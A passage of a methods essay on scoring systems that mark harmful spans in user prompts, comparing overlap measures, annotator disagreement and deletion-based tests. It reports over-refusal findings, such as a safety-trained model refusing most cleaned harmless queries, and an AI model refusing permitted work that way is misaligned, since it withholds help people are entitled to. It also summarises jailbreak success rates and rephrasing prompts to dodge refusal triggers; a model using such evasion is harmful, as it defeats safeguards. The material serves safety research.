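Harmless prompts need a better scoring rule than Mu-SHROOM's. When an answer contained no hallucination, a system got a correlation of 1 if it gave every token the same confidence, however high or low, so a program that marked everything got full credit. Mu-SHROOM contained few such answers, but a realistic collection of prompts would be mostly harmless, and the same rule would give full credit to a system that marked every harmless prompt as entirely harmful. Measuring the distance between the share of annotators who marked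 each token and the system's confidence in that token avoids this.

Systems would have to supply a confidence for each word. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes imitating a group of annotators by having several language models with different roles mark the same answer. This system came first in Hindi. But models that miss the same things would agree with each other where people do not.

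Training on graded labels can also have a drawback. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, trained classifiers on 6,731 Arabic comments that three people had each labelled as sexist or not. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of the majority label, brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The classifiers also could not reliably tell which comments were disputed. These labels covered whole comments, so the effect on spans may differ.

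Graded labels only postpone the choice of an aggregation rule. Software that deletes or masks harmful text must either keep "on my translation software" or remove it, and a share of 2/3 does not determine which, so whoever deploys the system has to set a cutoff. A low cutoff works like union and suits cases where missing harmful text is the worse error, while a high one works like intersection and preserves more of the legitimate request. With a merged reference, the people who built the dataset have already made this choice for every later user.

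## How the scoring rule changes precision and recall

Even with a single agreed reference, a system's score depends on the rule for comparing its output with that reference. Suppose the reference for the licence prompt is B's span, words 12 to 19, and three systems return A's span, C's span and the whole prompt. Their scores, counted over words, are as follows.

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
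|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 12 to 15 (A's span) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Words 8 to 19 (C's span) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Whole prompt | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

### Characters, words or whole spans

When F1 is computed over words, A's span scores clearly higher than a system that refuses the entire message. The two tie at 0.64 over characters, because the F1 of A's span falls and that of the whole prompt rises. The comparison of A and B as annotators also gives 0.64 over characters.

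Spaces between words also affect the score. None of the methods that Schouten and colleagues tested marked these spaces, so they tried joining neighbouring spans before scoring. Without that step, a system that found exactly the eight words of B's span would have a character F1 of 0.93, because it would miss the seven spaces in the reference.

Scoring rules also differ in whether they count unmarked words as a separate class. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of systems that find names in Arabic text, explains that precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy if a scorer pools every label, including the label for "nothing here", because each wrong word is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another. Under this rule, A's span would score 15/19, or 0.79. A system that marked nothing would score 0.58, or 0.93 if the user had also pasted in 100 harmless words of the cover letter.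 *DeformAr* avoids this problem by averaging over the labels.

When the unit is a whole span, a one-word span counts as much as a paragraph-long one. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences.

### How much overlap counts as a match

A scorer that counts whole spans needs a rule for deciding when two spans match. Under exact matching, all three outputs for the licence prompt score zero. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which covers systems that extract passages from research papers, criticises exact matching for counting even the smallest boundary error as both a false positive and a false negative. Over a whole dataset, missing a boundary by one word therefore lowers F1 more than returning nothing, which adds only a false negative.

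Other rules accept imperfect matches, but they differ in which ones.

| Rule | A's span | C's span | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start and end | No match | No match | No match |
| IoU of more than 0.5 | No match | Match | No match |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | Match | Match | No match |
| At least 80% of the reference and 40% of the output overlap | No match | Match | Match |
| Shared text is at least 80% of the shorter span | Match | Match | Match |
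| Any overlap | Match | Match | Match |

As with REMEDy's two versions of the rule, A's span passes only if the threshold includes 0.50. Its precision and recall are both 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Measured over characters, its IoU is 0.47, so it fails whether or not the threshold includes 0.50. If a paper reports an IoU threshold of 0.5 without stating the unit and how it treats ties, readers can't tell whether A's span would pass.

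The same threshold is also stricter for short spans. When one span contains the other, IoU is the shorter length divided by the longer. Adding one word to B's eight-word span gives an IoU of 0.89, but adding one word to the one-word reference "bypass" gives 0.50. Under the "more than" rule, only the output "bypass" would match that reference.

The 80% and 40% rule comes from DetEval, a measure of how well systems find text in images, which Belikova and Rykov adapted to spans. Under this rule, the overlap must cover 80% of the reference but only 40% of the output, so the whole prompt counts as a match and A's span does not.

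*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the overlap coefficient, which divides the overlap between two spans by the length of the shorter one. In one of its examples, a person's span has 60 characters, the candidate's has 40, and they share 34. The coefficient is 34/40, or 0.85, which counts as a match even though the IoU is only 0.52. The paper acknowledges that spans with substantially different boundaries can match under this rule. A worse flaw for harm localization is that a system that marks the whole prompt always gets a coefficient of 1.

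Scorers also have to handle spans that a system has split. *METC* (2026), a paper on classifying grammar corrections, matches each span in the output with at most one in the reference. If a system returned B's span as two halves, words 12 to 15 and words 16 to 19, its word-level scores would be perfect, but under one-to-one matching, one half would match and the other would count as a false positive, giving a precision of 0.50.

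Comparing scores under a strict rule and a lenient one can help diagnose errors. In *MisSpans*, accepting any overlap instead of requiring exact boundaries raised the F1 between the two annotators from 0.70 to 0.85. The F1 of DeepSeek-Reasoner, the best model at exact matching when given no example, rose from 0.30 to 0.43. The gap between people and model stayed at about 0.4, so boundary errors do not explain most of it. The researchers likewise found that the stronger models' main weakness was failing to find false statements. The models date from 2025, and the annotators' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers calculated them after settling one common kind of boundary dispute.

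The scoring rule can also affect whether a change to a system looks like an improvement. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in translations involving Arabic dialects. Widening the system's spans raised its score by 0.0090 under the contest's scorer, which is partly based on character F1, but by only 0.0019 under a rule that pairs spans and gives partial credit. The wider spans covered more of the reference characters but fitted the individual reference spans less precisely. Other changes, such as merging fragments, helped under both rules.

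### Averaging over prompts or pooling all text

Averaging F1 over prompts can give a different score from pooling the counts, for both systems and annotators. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) pools its character counts, following a recent translation contest.

Suppose a system marks B's span perfectly, for an F1 of 1.00. In a second prompt, the reference covers 72 words and the system finds only eight of them, with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.20. Averaging the two scores gives 0.60. Pooling the words from both prompts gives an F1 of 0.33, because the system found only 16 of the 80 reference words.

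Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) choose pooling in *Beyond Prompts*, a study of language models that mark translation errors. They note that an average gives every text equal weight however many errors it contains, which can make systems with low recall look better than they are. But pooling over words has a drawback for harmful prompts, because danger does not grow in proportion to length. A reference span of 320 words would count as much as 40 spans like B's, so a system could score well by handling a few long jailbreaks, even if it missed many short requests. Reporting both the pooled score and the average would reveal either problem.

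### Prompts with no reference span

Most prompts in ordinary use contain nothing harmful, so a localizer's behaviour on them matters a great deal. Under the Toxic Spans rule, any mark on such a prompt scores zero. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), another paper on translation errors, identifies a broader defect in F1. If an output shares no text with the reference, its F1 is zero whether it marks one character or a long span.

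Pooled F1 falls further the more words a system marks in a harmless prompt. Suppose a system marks B's span perfectly but also marks words in a harmless prompt. Its average F1 is 0.50 whether it marks one word there or 50, but its pooled F1 is 0.94 with one word and 0.24 with 50. Pooling still gives no credit for leaving a harmless prompt unmarked.

Leaving out harmless prompts can hide how often a system marks text in them. In experiments by Schouten and colleagues, BERT scored 74.9 on HateXplain's toxic posts but 12.3 on its non-toxic ones. Since a non-toxic post scores 1 only if the system marks nothing, BERT must have marked something in nearly 88% of them. The researchers had not tuned BERT for non-toxic posts in this setting. When they added a classifier that first decided whether a post was toxic, the score on non-toxic posts rose to 81.5, but the score on toxic posts fell to 59.5.

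Which version is better depends on the share of toxic posts. On toxic posts alone, BERT without the classifier leads by 15 points. If only 5% of posts were toxic, BERT would average 15.4 without the classifier and 80.4 with it. REMEDy's relaxed evaluation, which accepts an empty answer for harmless phrases, also changed the gaps between models considerably. Readers could work out the result for their own mix if papers separately reported the share of harmless prompts in which a system marks anything.

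### Weighting missed harm against withheld help

C's span suits a developer who mainly fears leaving harmful text in the prompt, and A's suits one who mainly fears withholding legitimate help. The weighted F-measure makes this preference explicit:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

The ordinary F1 has β = 1. A larger β favours recall and a smaller one favours precision. The effect is easier to see when the formula uses word counts:

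F_β = (1 + β²) × shared / ((1 + β²) × shared + β² × missed + wrongly marked).

A missed word counts β² times as much as a wrongly marked one. With β = 2 it counts four times as much, and with β = 0.5 a quarter as much.

| Output | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's span | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| C's span | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Whole prompt | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

A's span ranks first under F0.5, second under F1 and last under F2. It scores higher than C's span only if a missed word counts less than half as much as a wrongly marked one. It scores lower than even the whole prompt once a missed word counts about 1.4 times as much as a wrongly marked one.

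The ranking of published results can change in the same way. Popov and colleagues report a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.27 for a language model given instructions adapted from an existing guide for human annotators. A professional linguist had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.47. F-scores calculated from these figures put the linguist far ahead on F1 (0.46 against 0.36) and F2 (0.46 against 0.30), but the model slightly ahead on F0.5 (0.454 against 0.448).

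*METC* uses F0.5, which penalises an unnecessary mark more than a missed one. A filter for dangerous requests might need the opposite weighting. The right value of β depends on what the system is for, and a developer should choose it before seeing the results, because a value chosen afterwards can favour almost any system.

Weighting also makes the choice of reference more important. Swapping the output and the reference leaves F1 unchanged but changes F2. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares two sets of human annotations of translation errors. The more thorough set covered 90% of the errors in the other set, which covered 21% of the errors in the thorough one. Treating these shares as recall and precision gives an F1 of 0.34 whichever set is the reference. F2 is 0.54 when the thorough set is scored against the other, and 0.25 when the other is scored against the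 thorough set.

Like recall, the weighted F-measure treats all missed words alike, so refusing the whole licence prompt gets a higher F2 score than marking A's span. Weighting by severity can help a little. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* reports a version of F1 that gives half credit when the system finds an error but gets its severity wrong. Popov and colleagues report recall for severe errors separately, and their best system found 82% of severe errors and 60% of all errors. A harm dataset could support similar measures if annotators rated how dangerous each span was.

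### Six measures applied to the same human spans

In *Mycelium* (October 2026), Belikova and Rykov scored Mu-SHROOM's English annotators against one another using six measures, including character F1. The test covered 154 answers and 1,665 sets of spans from individual annotators.

| Measure | Majority reference | Union reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | −0.217 |
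| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | −0.085 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | −0.099 |
| DetEval, adapted to spans | 0.574 | 0.239 | −0.335 |
| CLEval, adapted to spans | 0.626 | 0.559 | −0.067 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | +0.340 |

Both columns use the same annotator spans. Exact F1 falls by three quarters because a union of many people's spans rarely has the same boundaries as any one person's. Character F1 and IoU fall much less, since most of the marked text still overlaps. CLEval, another measure from image research, behaves much like character F1.

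These figures are averages over answers, and by that measure IoU drops by 0.10 when the union replaces the majority reference. When Belikova and Rykov pooled the counts instead, IoU rose slightly, from 0.455 with the majority reference to 0.461 with the union. A researcher who reported only pooled IoU could conclude that the choice between the two references makes no difference.

The researchers proposed Span Coverage F1 for references that mark a region where the error lies, rather than the only correct boundaries. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and its recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one whole predicted span. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

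If B's span were the reference for the licence prompt, A's span would score 1.00 and C's would score 0 because it starts too early. If C's span were the reference, all three spans would score 1.00. The measure rises with the union reference because a larger region contains more of the annotators' spans.

The argument for such a measure is that people often differ in the way A and B do. Of 6,280 pairs of annotations that were neither empty nor identical, 22.3% had the same number of spans, with one annotator's spans nested inside the other's. In a further test, Belikova and Rykov selected 376 cases where an annotator's spans lay strictly inside the union of the others'. The average character IoU was 0.503, almost exactly the usual threshold, so a rule requiring an IoU above 0.5 would probably reject many of these spans, while Span Coverage F1 accepts them all.

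However, Span Coverage F1 ignores how much of the reference a system finds. A prediction of one character inside each reference span covered only 3.1% of the reference text on average but scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.031 for character IoU. In the licence prompt, a system that marked only the "b" of "bypass" would get full marks against A, B or C. The researchers therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU when the extent of a span matters. Extent matters for a filter that deletes what it marks. C's span may suit such a filter better, but it scores zero against B's on Span Coverage F1.

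### Human scores as a benchmark

The annotators' character F1 of 0.653 can serve as a benchmark for systems tested on the same answers. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) goes further, with the main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. This is intuitive because a system cannot match both annotators when they contradict each other.

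A system can match each annotator better than the annotators match one another. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. A model could exceed the agreement between annotators, especially when they were noisy and applied different criteria. In the licence prompt, for example, the pairwise F1 values for A, B and C average 0.66, but a system that returned B's span, the middle one, would average 0.82 against the three. It would exceed the human figure by avoiding extremes, without being any better at recognising harm.

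In a study by Popov and colleagues, three professional linguists each marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The researchers used two linguists' annotations as references and scored the third linguist's against each, which gave an average F1 of 45.5. Their best system, which combines the outputs of three language models, scored 52.1 by the same procedure. Its precision was about the same as the third linguist's (45.8 against 44.3), but its recall was much higher (60.3 against 46.8).

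However, the linguist agreed with the experts' scores more often than the system did when deciding which of two translations was better overall (75.3% of the time, compared with 69.3%).

The human benchmark also depends on who the annotators are. Popov and colleagues scored annotations from an earlier translation contest, whose annotators had followed different instructions, against those of the same two linguists. The contest annotators had an F1 of 20.6, lower than every automatic system in the comparison, but the highest precision, 61.9. They marked few errors, and the linguists agreed with most of them. A paper that used these annotators as its human benchmark could report that every system it tested was better than people by F1.

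Systems can also exceed human scores by learning how one group of annotators works. If every reference in a dataset came from A, a system trained on A's earlier spans could learn to stop after the object of the verb, and would then outscore both B and C on the licence prompt. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes this effect in recordings of brain activity. The researchers explain that agreement between raters did not limit the models' accuracy on a dataset labelled by one team because a model can learn to replicate that team's judgment.

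A model can learn annotation conventions from examples in its prompt, without training. Popov and colleagues put sample annotations from several sources in a model's prompt. Its F1 improved with samples that their own linguists had made under the same protocol as the references, but fell from 39.3 to 37.0 with samples from the earlier contest that had been converted to the new protocol. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the samples, but the linguists' samples also showed the model more directly where these references begin and end.

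Matching human agreement may not be much of an achievement either. Kasner and colleagues found that some language models matched or exceeded the agreement between crowd workers at marking errors in generated reports. They also checked 108 of the human annotations for that task and judged only 45.3% correct.

A reference made by merging annotations can still be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that how much merged labels differ from the true answers is unknown. Schouten and colleagues examined a sample of the errors that systems made on the dataset they were not trained on, and considered the reference doubtful in 40.9% of the errors on HateXplain and 23.5% of those on Toxic Spans. Systems may therefore have lost some points because of problems with the labels.

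To test whether a system has learned particular annotators' habits, researchers can have new people mark the same test prompts under the same written instructions, then score both the system and the original annotators against the new annotations. If the system's lead over the original annotators shrinks, part of that lead probably came from imitating their habits. This test would not detect conventions that come from the instructions, which would require annotators with different instructions, like those of HateXplain and Toxic Spans.

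## Testing a marked span by removing it

All the scores so far compare a system's output with reference spans, but a removal test needs no reference. Researchers delete the words the system marked, then check whether the remaining text is harmless and whether it still contains the legitimate request. The table applies the test to the licence prompt, assuming a judge who considers the bypass harmful.

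| Deleted text | What remains | Harmless? | Translation request kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's span | "Translate my cover letter into French and tell me how to on my translation software." | Yes | Yes |
| B's span | "Translate my cover letter into French and tell me how to." | Yes | Yes |
| C's span | "Translate my cover letter into French and." | Yes | Yes |
| "on my translation software" | "Translate my cover letter into French and tell me how to bypass the licence check." | No | Yes |
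| Whole prompt | Nothing | Yes | No |

All three annotators' spans pass, so the test does not penalize a system for choosing one reasonable boundary over another. It also distinguishes A's span from "on my translation software", although both have the same F1 against B's span.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The best-known formulas for removal come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, the benchmark from which HateXplain took token F1 and IoU F1. They measure how a classifier's confidence changes. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its original verdict when it reads text x, r the marked words, and x ∖ r the text without them. Then:

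- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x ∖ r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a classifier gives the licence prompt a 0.90 probability of being unsafe. The probability falls to 0.10 when A's span is removed and is 0.85 when only A's span is kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.80, so the verdict depended heavily on those words. Sufficiency is 0.05. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the marked words alone nearly reproduce the verdict.

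DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausible rationales, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which the model relied on. Their results show that one rationale can be more plausible than another but less faithful. They compared words chosen by a model's attention weights with words chosen by LIME, a method that repeatedly alters a text and measures how the prediction changes. On five of seven datasets, attention weights ranked the words people had marked higher than LIME did, but deleting LIME's words lowered the model's confidence more on all seven. On one set of reading questions, the average drop was 0.213 for LIME, 0.036 for attention and 0.029 for words chosen at random. LIME has an advantage here because it selects words by a procedure similar to the test.

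Human labels don't always score well on removal tests either. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, deleted human-marked words from texts in six datasets. Average comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa, their most accurate model. A low score could mean that the annotators missed evidence or that the model relied on the wrong words, but it doesn't show which.

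The same distinction matters for prompts. A crude classifier might flag "How long does recovery from bypass surgery take?" because it contains the word "bypass". Deleting that word would change the verdict, so a span containing it would have high comprehensiveness even though nothing in the question is harmful. In the XSB study, Yuan and colleagues tested a method that masks one word at a time and measures the effect on the model's output. Its accuracy against the human-checked keywords was 0.71, the lowest of the three methods they tested.

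### Removal tests on prompts and conversations

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, delete one sentence of a prompt at a time. For each scenario, they write one answer that follows the safety policy and one that violates it. The safety margin is the difference between the log-likelihoods that the model assigns to them, each averaged over its tokens:

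M(x) = log p(safe answer | x) − log p(unsafe answer | x).

The leave-one-out score of a sentence s is the change in the margin when s is gone:

ΔM(s) = M(x ∖ s) − M(x).

A positive score means the sentence made the unsafe answer relatively more likely. The method deletes sentences that score above 0.2, may add protective ones, and keeps the edited prompt only if the margin rises by at least 0.1.

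The researchers tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in five scenarios, including privacy leaks and dangerous chemical advice. In the privacy scenario, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. The sentence that added urgency raised the risk most, while an instruction to protect personal data lowered it. Deleting the urgent sentence, adding a policy statement and reinforcing the protective sentences raised the margin by 14.41. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with a per-token average, since it would multiply the per-token odds by about 1.8 million. It also combines the effects of deleting and adding text. The average margin over five reworded questions rose in every scenario.

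These results show that leave-one-out scores can identify sentences that make a small model more likely to answer unsafely. The sentences tested were instructions around the request, so the results don't show whether the method can find the harmful words in a user's message. The licence prompt is one sentence, so the method would need to remove units smaller than a sentence. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the edited prompts still worked for their original task, and they left a comparison with human labels to future work.

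In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) ran a larger test on conversations in which harm builds up over several messages. They made their labels by replacing a message or span with neutral text and replaying the conversation. If the unsafe score fell by at least 0.40, they counted the replaced text as strong evidence. They then trained a system, MTAG-Probe, to find such evidence.

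MTAG-Probe was evaluated by deleting the 15% of the user's words that it ranked highest and having the original model rewrite its later answers. Of the final answers that had been unsafe, 84.3% became safe. The controls suggest that finding the right message mattered more than finding the right words. Deleting the top-ranked words changed 48.4% of MTAG-Probe's own verdicts from unsafe to safe. Deleting random spans within the messages it had selected changed 44.0%, and deleting random spans across the conversation changed 11.0%. A system could therefore do well on this test with quite inaccurate word boundaries.

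The study provides further evidence that words that look dangerous may not be the ones that matter. On a separate set of conversations, deleting the text MTAG-Probe chose changed 50.6% of the verdicts of Llama Guard, an independent safety classifier. Random deletion changed 17.7%, and deletion based on a list of suspicious words changed 7.2%.

Deletion can also make a prompt ungrammatical, as it does with A's span, and a model may react to the broken sentence instead of the missing content. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) therefore also tests replacing influential words with neutral words or antonyms. Editing the words its method selected cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 46.3% to 24.2%. This was better than the paraphrasing and other word-scoring methods tested, but about half of the previously successful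 attacks would still have worked.

### Checking that the legitimate request survives

The studies above mainly measure safety. A full removal test must also check how much help is left, and counting the words that survive isn't enough. *First Token Matters* (2026) gives instructions for rewriting harmful prompts with as few changes as possible. One example turns "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" into "Write a tutorial on how to build a model". Seven of the nine words survive, but the new prompt asks for something else. That is fine for the paper's purpose, which is to compare how a model processes similar prompts.

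*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a better measure. It trains a guard model to rewrite borderline queries, with separate rewards for safety and usefulness. The WildGuard classifier judges whether the rewritten query is safe. Another model scores how well an answer to the rewritten query serves the original one, so a safe but irrelevant rewrite should score poorly. For queries labelled borderline harmful, though, half of this usefulness score compares the answer with the rewritten query instead of the original, which weakens the check.

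With the largest version of the guard, the average success rate of five jailbreak methods against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 0.4%. In a standard comparison of answers to ordinary instructions, rewriting raised the model's win rate from 36.1% to 41.3%. After a correction for answer length, the rate barely changed (36.9% to 36.5%), so rewriting seems to have preserved helpfulness without clearly improving it. But the guard rejects queries it classifies as completely harmful instead of rewriting them. If it put the licence prompt in that class, the user would lose the translation too. WildGuard judged the rewrites in training and in part of the evaluation, so training may have fitted the guard to that classifier in particular.

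*SHARD* (2026) also reports helpfulness and harmlessness separately for a method that rewrites prompts while trying to preserve what the user wants to know. One weakness of rewriting, which deletion avoids, is that an editor can add reassuring text without removing anything. When Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o edit unsafe responses to make them safe, one edit left the content unchanged and added that the scenario was fictional.

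*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a procedure for repairing the saved instructions of AI agents. A model deletes the smallest span that requires an unsafe action, and it may not add safeguards or rewrite harmless instructions. A program then audits what remains. If two rounds of deletion don't produce a valid, less risky version, the procedure keeps the original and attaches the audit results. The same rules would suit a test of marked spans in prompts, although leaving the rest of the text unchanged doesn't guarantee that the repaired instructions still work.

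### Redundant harm and joint harm

Even with a perfect judge, removal may not identify a single correct span. Suppose a user asks how to "bypass the licence check or forge an activation key". Each phrase is harmful alone, so deleting one leaves a harmful request. A leave-one-out test would score both phrases zero, the same as a harmless phrase.

Carton and colleagues found a comment in a dataset of personal attacks that contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only the first. That insult alone was enough for the model to classify the comment as an attack, yet deleting it lowered the model's confidence by just 0.001.

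When two questions are harmful only together, the removal test cannot determine which one to mark. Suppose someone asks where a former partner now lives and when she leaves for work. Together the answers would help a stalker wait for her. If the judge considers each question harmless alone, deleting either one is enough. If one annotator marks the first question and another marks the second, both spans pass, even though the annotators' F1 against each other is zero. The user could also ask the deleted question in the next message. Some judges would object to the question about her address even on its own, and then a span would pass only if it included that question.

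The two ERASER scores can distinguish these cases. The table assumes a judge that returns 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text.

| Case | Deletions that leave harmless text | Comprehensiveness of one part | Sufficiency of one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part is harmful alone | Both parts together | 0 | 0 |
| The parts are harmful only together | Either part, or both | 1 | 1 |

Methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, average a phrase's effect over different combinations of the other phrases. Each part would then get a score of 0.5 in both cases, which shows that both parts matter but not how they interact.

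### A penalty for deleting too much

Marking the whole prompt ensures that no harmful text remains after deletion. It also gets the best possible sufficiency score, since the marked text is identical to the original. Any test based on safety alone therefore needs a penalty for the amount of text removed. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that a search for injected prompts has to look for the shortest text that a detector flags, because the detector may also flag longer stretches containing it.

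One simple penalty adds the share of deleted words to the judged harm of the remainder:

cost = h(x ∖ r) + λ × |r| / |x|.

Here h is the judged probability that the remainder is harmful, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for deleted text. If λ is 0.5 and h is 0 for every remainder, the score (lower is better) is 0.50 for deleting the whole prompt, 0.32 for C's span, 0.21 for B's and 0.11 for A's. The penalty stops deletion of the whole prompt from scoring best, but it also brings back a preference about boundaries, because A's span now beats the other two by being shorter. Deleting only "bypass" would score 0.03 if the judge accepted the garbled remainder as harmless.

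A penalty that counts only words removed from "Translate my cover letter into French" would leave A, B and C tied and still penalise deleting the whole prompt. Someone would have to mark the legitimate request first, so the test would again need a reference. People may agree more easily on that request than on the harmful span, at least in prompts like this one. For the questions about the former partner, it is unclear which words the penalty should count.

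To detect padding without a fixed penalty, Carton and colleagues delete random portions of the marked words and track how quickly both scores get worse. If many of the words are irrelevant, both scores should change slowly. A span like C's might show this pattern if the judge ignores "tell me how to".

### Who judges the remainder

The removal test replaces a dispute about word boundaries with a judgment about all the remaining text. That judgment can also be wrong, and it depends heavily on the judge. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from harmful queries, then kept only the versions that GPT-4o was willing to answer. One query about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a query about retrieving documents "legally and securely".

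They then gave these cleaned queries to a Llama 3 model whose safety training others had removed. It refused 3.6% of them. After the researchers trained it only on refusing harmful queries, it refused 100%. When they added harmless examples to the training, it still refused 71.4%. If refusals by either trained version were used to judge whether the harmful words had been removed, most of these queries would be wrongly counted as still containing them.

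A judge can also accept a prompt that is still harmful. In the XSB study, Yuan and colleagues rephrased prompts to avoid words that trigger refusals while keeping the user's intent. All four models they tested then complied with 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts. The harm may therefore remain even if a model answers the prompt with the marked span removed.

Judging the model's answer instead of the remaining text makes the result depend on which model answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* tested 6,000 prompts on seven models. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

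The judge also needs to see what the system deleted. In the knife-whittling example from Anthropic's constitution, deleting "so that I can kill my sister" leaves an ordinary craft question, so the span passes the test. But the user still wants to kill someone, and the model would now explain how to make the weapon. Deleting the request for instructions instead would prevent this, but the remaining threat might fail the test. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the judge the original message and asking whether it would be safe to answer the remaining text for that user.

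### When removal is the better test

The removal test is most useful for evaluating a filter that deletes what it marks, because it measures what the filter is supposed to achieve. Scoring such a filter against reference spans can understate its value. In one setting, PromptLocate missed about a quarter of the inserted words but still stopped nearly all the attacks. The removal test also works well when people agree that a prompt is harmful and why, but disagree about where the harmful part starts and ends, as A, B and C do.

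The removal test helps much less when people disagree about whether the prompt is harmful at all, since they are likely to disagree about some of the text left after removal too. Automated judges also disagree. When Subramanian and colleagues replayed 182 unsafe conversations without deleting anything, one judge labeled 99 of the final answers unsafe and the other labeled only 51. The success rate after deletion was 84.3% with either judge, but the two figures cover different sets of conversations. Removal is also a poor test of spans that people will read as explanations, because A's four words and C's twelve both pass.

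Researchers can reuse a reference for every system they test, but testing by removal requires a new judgment of what remains for each output. For REMEDy's 900 test prompts, three human judges would have to make 2,700 judgments per system. A classifier could replace them, but its mistakes could consistently favour one system, especially one trained against the same classifier. Researchers could also reduce the work by using people only for near misses, where a system's span overlaps the reference but doesn't match it. REMEDy defends its IoU threshold with three such examples in its appendix, and judging what remains after each deletion would test that defence more directly than trying a different threshold.
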